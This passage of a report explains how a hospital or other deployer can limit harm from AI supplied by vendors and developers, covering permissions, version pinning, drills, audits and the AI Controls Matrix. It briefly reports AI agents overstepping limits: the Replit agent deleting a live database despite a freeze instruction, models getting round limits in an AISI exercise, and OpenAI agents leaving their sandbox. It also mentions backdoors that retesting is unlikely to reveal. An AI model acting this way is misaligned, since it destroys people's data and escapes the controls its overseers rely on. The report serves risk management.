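A firm cannot pay more compensation than its assets are worth, whatever its contract promises. Suppose the grid operator, worth $2 billion, buys its agent from an integrator worth $300 million, and the integrator promises unlimited compensation. If the agent causes the $50 billion blackout, the two firms together can pay at most $2.3 billion, whichever of them the contract makes responsible. A $500 million insurance policy would cover another 1 per cent of the loss. The people and businesses in the region would bear at least $47.2 billion unless another company or the government paid.

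Contracts also bind only the firms that sign them. If a patient has a legal claim against a developer, the hospital cannot waive it, and the liability cap in the hospital's contract does not reduce it. Even the person harmed cannot waive some statutory liability. The developer might demand reimbursement from the hospital under an indemnity, but the patient can still collect from the developer if the hospital is bankrupt.

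Outsiders with no legal claim gain nothing from these agreements. The German bank and its integrator could negotiate a generous liability cap, strict tests and full insurance for the bank, and the unpaid suppliers would still be €148 million short. The suppliers also had no chance to ask for better tests in return for a higher price, because neither firm needed their agreement.

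## What a deployer can do, and what risk remains

Contracts and insurance mostly settle who pays for a loss. To make the loss smaller or less likely, a deployer has to change how it buys and uses AI. In the earlier formula for expected loss, p × q × L, a single deployer has almost no influence over p, the chance that something goes wrong upstream. It has much more influence over q, the chance that the problem reaches the deployer or passes through it, and over L, the size of the harm.

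The hospital from earlier sections discharges 60 patients a day with the help of an AI assistant, and it wants an agent to remove duplicate entries from medication lists. Its options for reducing risk start with its own software and extend to vendors, developers and other buyers.

### Tracing the models inside products

The hospital can start by asking each software vendor which models and versions its product uses, which cloud company it accesses them through, and what the product does when a model is unavailable. Vendors can answer in a standard format called a software bill of materials, which Morgan Lewis' *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) compares to an ingredients list. In May the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) recommended that a version for AI include, among other things, the system's components and the supply-chain relationships behind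 them. Such a list could show the hospital that a product contains LiteLLM.

If the hospital has 200 software products and each takes two hours to trace, the work takes 400 hours, or ten weeks for one person. The list also goes out of date. If each vendor changes a model or supplier twice a year, an average of more than one entry changes each day.

Tracing lets the hospital find out whether a reported incident affects it, but does not prevent harm by itself. Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, used a company called Fireworks AI to analyse customers' AI chats for a feature called Insights. On 23 October this autumn, attackers broke into a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines, and they reached those machines the next day (Cornelißen (2026), in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*). Notion cut its connections to Fireworks and disabled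 Insights in early November, but the attackers may already have had the chats. The breach affected fewer than 1 per cent of Notion's workspaces, and most of the transcripts could not be attributed to anyone (Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*). But if a nurse had typed a patient's name into one of those chats, that patient would still have been exposed.

A hospital using Notion would have had to trace three companies, including Notion and the cloud company, to find the one where the attack began. Even a complete list of those companies would not have protected the hospital, because it would have shown Fireworks as keeping no data. Fireworks had promised this in its contract with Notion, and Notion discovered only during its investigation that Fireworks had kept some.

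### Ranking uses by the harm they could do

A hospital cannot test 200 products equally carefully, so it has to decide which to test most carefully. For each one, it can estimate how many patients a fault could affect, and how badly, before staff notice it.

Suppose an update makes three tools wrong in one case in 20. The discharge assistant writes 60 summaries a day and staff notice the problem after three days, by which time nine patients have a wrong summary. A tool that texts appointment reminders sends 2,000 messages a day, so in three days 300 patients get the wrong time. The medication agent works through 20,000 lists in one night and puts errors in 1,000 of them before the morning shift. The reminder errors affect more patients than the summary errors, but a missed appointment usually does less harm than a wrong instruction about a blood thinner. The medication agent ranks highest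 on both the number of errors and the harm each one can do.

This takes a few meetings and costs little. Its main weakness is that staff can only rank the failures they think of. Rankings also become outdated when a vendor adds a feature, such as when a drafting tool can now send its drafts. Rating providers instead of individual uses is a common shortcut that makes the rankings less reliable. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), guidance from a non-profit that writes security standards, suggests recording a risk rating for each provider, but if one vendor supplies both the menu planner and the medication agent, the hospital needs a separate rating for each.

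### Limiting permissions and keeping irreversible actions with people

The medication agent had permission to edit every record, and in one night it caused 40 patients to miss their evening dose. The hospital could instead let the agent only propose deletions, with each old entry staying active until a pharmacist confirms the change.

Suppose one list in 50 contains a real duplicate. The agent then makes 400 correct proposals and 40 wrong ones. The pharmacist needs a little over seven hours to check them at a minute each. If she misses one wrong proposal in 20, two patients lose a dose instead of 40. If she gets tired and misses one in five, eight patients lose one. The hospital gives up some of the time it hoped to save and avoids at least four-fifths of the harm.

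The records system itself has to enforce the limit, because an instruction to the agent can fail. In the Replit case, an instruction to freeze changes did not stop the agent from deleting a live database. Backups need separate credentials, because the command that deleted PocketOS's data also deleted its backups. The hospital should also list the actions nobody can reverse, such as dispensing a drug or emailing a dose to a patient's family doctor, and require a person to carry them out.

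Such limits are probably the most valuable measure for a hospital, because they reduce the harm from faults nobody has discovered yet. But the evidence comes mainly from accidents and developers' simulations, and little of it shows how much the limits reduce harm in working hospitals. Limits can also fail against a capable agent, as they did when AISI told Astra models to attack a simulated network.

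### Pinning and retesting model versions

Pinning keeps a product on one exact version of a model until the hospital has tested the next one. The test needs past cases from the hospital's own work, including difficult ones, with known correct answers.

The number of test cases strongly affects how reliably the hospital can detect a worse version. Suppose the current version makes one error in 500 lists and the next makes one in 100. The hospital runs 500 cases and rejects any version that makes four or more errors. It would wrongly reject a version as good as the current one only about 2 per cent of the time, but it would accept the worse version about 26 per cent of the time. If it ran 2,000 cases and rejected any version that made ten or more errors, each kind of mistake would happen less than 1 per cent of the time.

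If a pharmacist needs three minutes to determine the right answer for each case, 2,000 cases take 100 hours. She does most of this work once, and repeating the test on later versions takes little extra work. Several hospitals could share the work, although each would still need some cases of its own.

The hospital in this example has no account with the developer, so it depends on the vendor to pin the version and offer the next one for testing. Pinning also can't keep a model running after the developer retires it, or stop the developer from changing the safeguards around it. Pinning Fable 5, for example, would not have stopped Anthropic from adding a classifier before the model returned in July. Retesting is also unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

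### Rehearsing a switch to another model or to manual work

The hospital won't know whether its fallback plan works until staff use it, so it could turn off the discharge assistant for one day twice a year. Each drill would take about 15 extra staff hours and would show whether enough people still know how to write summaries and where to find the templates. Managers should hold at least one drill on a busy day and be ready to turn the assistant back on if patients start to wait too long.

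A drill in which everyone knows the assistant is off does not test one important failure. If the model refuses a request, the vendor's software might file an empty summary as finished. The hospital can ask the vendor to trigger a refusal in a test copy of the system and see whether anyone gets an alert.

If the fallback is a second model, it should pass the same 2,000 cases as the first. A second model protects against a suspension or an outage at one developer but does much less about errors that both models share. Suspensions and outages are easier to handle with an open-weight model, because many companies can run the same one. A customer that stops using one host, as Notion did with Fireworks, can move to another without changing the model or rewriting its prompts.

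The drills also prepare the hospital for harm caused by others. If criminals lock its records, staff will need the same manual procedures, whether or not the attack involved AI. But a drill at one hospital cannot show whether a substitute model could handle the demand if every hospital switched to it on the same day.

### Reading system cards and safety frameworks

A system card covers one model. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer looks for and what it will do if it finds them. Both are free, and a technically trained employee can read a card in a day or two.

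The hospital can learn from a card which kinds of mistake the developer measured, how often they happened in its tests, which safeguards were on, and how long outside evaluators had with the model. It can use some of this to question its vendor. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol did much better in OpenAI's office tests with a confirmation policy, so a hospital whose vendor uses Sol should ask whether the product includes one and whether the vendor will notify the hospital before removing it.

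A card cannot show how often the model will misread the hospital's medication lists, or whether the vendor has changed the model's instructions since last month. It can also be wrong, as OpenAI's first health scores for Astra were.

A framework is mostly a set of promises, so its value depends on whether the developer keeps them. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group said this might have broken California's SB 53. If the accusation is right, a hospital that read only the framework would not have known that any assessments were missing.

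Independent tests would help, but American buyers now have fewer of them. The US government's centre for testing AI models has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI.

### Reporting incidents

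One hospital's error reports, combined with those from other hospitals, can help reveal a fault that no hospital could identify alone. Suppose each of 600 hospitals normally has 10 serious medication errors a year, and a new model adds one more at each. A single hospital would not notice the increase, because its yearly count varies by about three by chance. Across all 600, the expected total would rise from 6,000 to 6,600, which would be obvious because chance moves that total by only about 77.

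This works only if hospitals report to the same place, describe errors in the same way and record which model was involved. Many hospitals will not know the model, which is another reason to trace it. The developer also needs to see the reports, since it is often the only firm that can fix the fault for everyone.

How quickly a vendor reports a breach also matters. Attackers reached Fireworks' machines on 24 October, and Notion wrote to affected customers on 9 November, 16 days later. Part of the delay came before Notion knew which data were involved. A hospital can require faster notice from its own vendor, but the vendor can only pass on what its suppliers have told it.

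Reporting mostly benefits other hospitals, while the hospital that reports takes the legal and reputational risk. Many deployers will probably stay silent, because few laws yet require them to report an AI fault. A report also comes after somebody has been harmed, so if the first failure is a catastrophe, reporting can only help prevent later ones.

### Joint pressure from large buyers

A developer will probably refuse if a single hospital asks it to keep an old model version running for six more months. Suppose the extension would cost the developer $3 million and save each hospital $10,000 in rushed testing. One hospital's savings could not justify the extension, but 600 hospitals would together save $6 million, twice what it would cost.

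Buyers could also ask for longer notice of changes, prompt incident reports, or outside inspection of how a developer runs dangerous tests. Of the measures discussed here, only the last could reduce the danger from the developer's own tests. If OpenAI's customers had jointly insisted on stricter isolation for its cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI had agreed, they might have reduced the danger to outsiders such as Hugging Face.

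The evidence that customers can get AI developers to take more precautions is indirect. Anthropic withdrew hidden limits on Fable 5 after researchers and developers complained, and cloud customers eventually got suppliers to accept more responsibility for outages. In both cases the buyers wanted a better product for themselves, and they may press much less hard for precautions that mainly protect strangers.

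Each buyer also has a reason to leave the campaign to the others, because it gets the longer notice period whether or not it joins. Competition law may complicate joint negotiation, so buyers would need legal advice before attempting it. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports a lawsuit accusing four developers of unlawfully agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Even a developer that accepts every demand has no control over criminals who use another company's model.

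### The AI Controls Matrix

Buyers who all use one standard can make the same demands without negotiating together. One such standard is the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. Version 1.1, published in mid-2026, has 247 control objectives in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). A control objective describes what a safeguard should achieve, such as independent security testing at regular intervals. One domain, with 13 controls, covers threats to the model, including poisoned training data and stolen weights.

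The matrix divides the work among five roles. The model provider, application provider and AI customer correspond to the developer, integrator and deployer. The other two are cloud companies and "orchestrated service providers", which supply the layer between models and applications. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* explains that in the first version, some controls belong to the model provider, some to the customer, and others to both.

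Under the customer guidelines' control on yearly independent assessments, providers hire qualified assessors and, where applicable, have them attack the system. The customer reads the resulting report, looks for gaps that affect its own use and raises any concerns. Under the guidelines, customers should focus their own threat analysis on insider misuse and abuse of business processes in their own environment. This division of work matches what a hospital can see, but it leaves the hospital relying on other firms' documents for most of what it knows about the model.

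A 320-question form accompanies the matrix. A vendor can complete it once and send it to all 600 hospitals, instead of filling in a different form for each. Under the STAR for AI programme, firms can publish a self-assessment in the Alliance's registry for Level 1 or get a third-party audit for Level 2. A buyer should check which level a vendor has, because at Level 1 nobody outside the firm has checked the answers.

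The matrix does not replace legal advice. Bregkou reports that 50 of the 247 controls fully correspond to something in the EU AI Act, 112 partly do and 85 do not. These figures do not show how much of the Act the matrix leaves out, so a hospital could satisfy all 247 controls and still breach the law.

### The Catastrophic Risk Annex

In April 2026 the Alliance announced that it would extend the matrix to cover extreme risks, such as uncontrolled behaviour by AI systems. The CSAI Foundation, a non-profit that the Alliance launched, began the project in June with money from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The foundation plans to run pilot audits in 2027 and finish the project that December, according to its *Catastrophic Risk Annex*.

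Under the original plan in the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026), the Foundation would write the controls and a catalogue of dangerous scenarios by September 2026, and work out how to test them by December. AI developers, cloud companies and ordinary enterprises would join the pilots. The plan's examples include checking that an agent cannot bypass human approval, and that emergency shutdown and rollback still work under pressure. A hospital could use such tests on its medication agent.

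The annex is still a plan. At the end of July, the Foundation's project page contained no draft controls and listed 2026 to 2027 as the period for writing them. On 5 August, a Cloud Security Alliance press release (2026) still described their development as future work. The Foundation does not appear to have published a draft since, so a vendor cannot truthfully claim to comply with the annex yet. There will be no evidence that auditors can apply the controls consistently until the Foundation has run the pilots, and evidence that the controls prevent catastrophes will be much harder to get.

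### Whether audits only certify paperwork

A sceptic would say that a hospital can pass an audit without anyone making the model safer. The auditor checks that the hospital has read its vendor's report, and the vendor has read the developer's. If each of three such documents has a 90 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 73 per cent. In the Notion case, a contract promised that Fireworks would keep no data, and an auditor who checked only the contract would have approved the arrangement.

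Independent evaluators of the models sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest, as Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports. California passed laws in September to set standards for these evaluators and create a register of them. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that frontier systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Six companies promised independent assessments in a White House accord in September, but the promise is voluntary, and the assessors report to a committee of each company's board. None of the accord's four commitments gives a deployer such as a hospital the right to see the results.

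A certificate could increase the danger. If certified controls cut the medication agent's rate of harmful errors by a third, but the reassured hospital then gives it twice as many lists, the expected harm rises by a third.

The objection is right about documents and about p. No audit of a hospital could have stopped OpenAI's agents from leaving their sandbox. The objection is weaker against tests of how a system behaves. If an auditor orders the medication agent to stop and it continues, the hospital learns of a fault that no policy document would have revealed. For a firm that runs critical systems, q and L determine whether an upstream fault becomes a disaster, so such a test can be worth far more than it costs. A buyer should therefore ask which failures the auditor tried to cause.

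The table shows which exposure each measure reduces and what risk the hospital still has afterwards.

| Measure | Exposure reduced | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing models | Customer and channel, through a faster response | Vendors' answers are wrong or out of date |
| Ranking uses | Customer and channel, by directing effort | Failures nobody imagined; tools that gain new powers |
| Limiting permissions | Mainly channel | Errors the pharmacist approves; agents that get round the limits |
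| Pinning and retesting | Customer and channel | Rare faults, backdoors, forced retirement and changed safeguards |
| Rehearsing a switch | Customer; bystander if an attack disables systems | Errors both models share; substitutes overloaded when everyone switches |
| Reading cards and frameworks | Customer and channel, through better choices | Untested settings, mistaken results and broken promises |
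| Reporting incidents | Mainly other firms' exposure | Harm before the first report; firms that stay silent |
| Joint pressure | Potentially all three | Developers that refuse; criminals and developers outside the agreement |
| Audits against the matrix | Customer and channel | False attestations; hazards in the developer's own testing |
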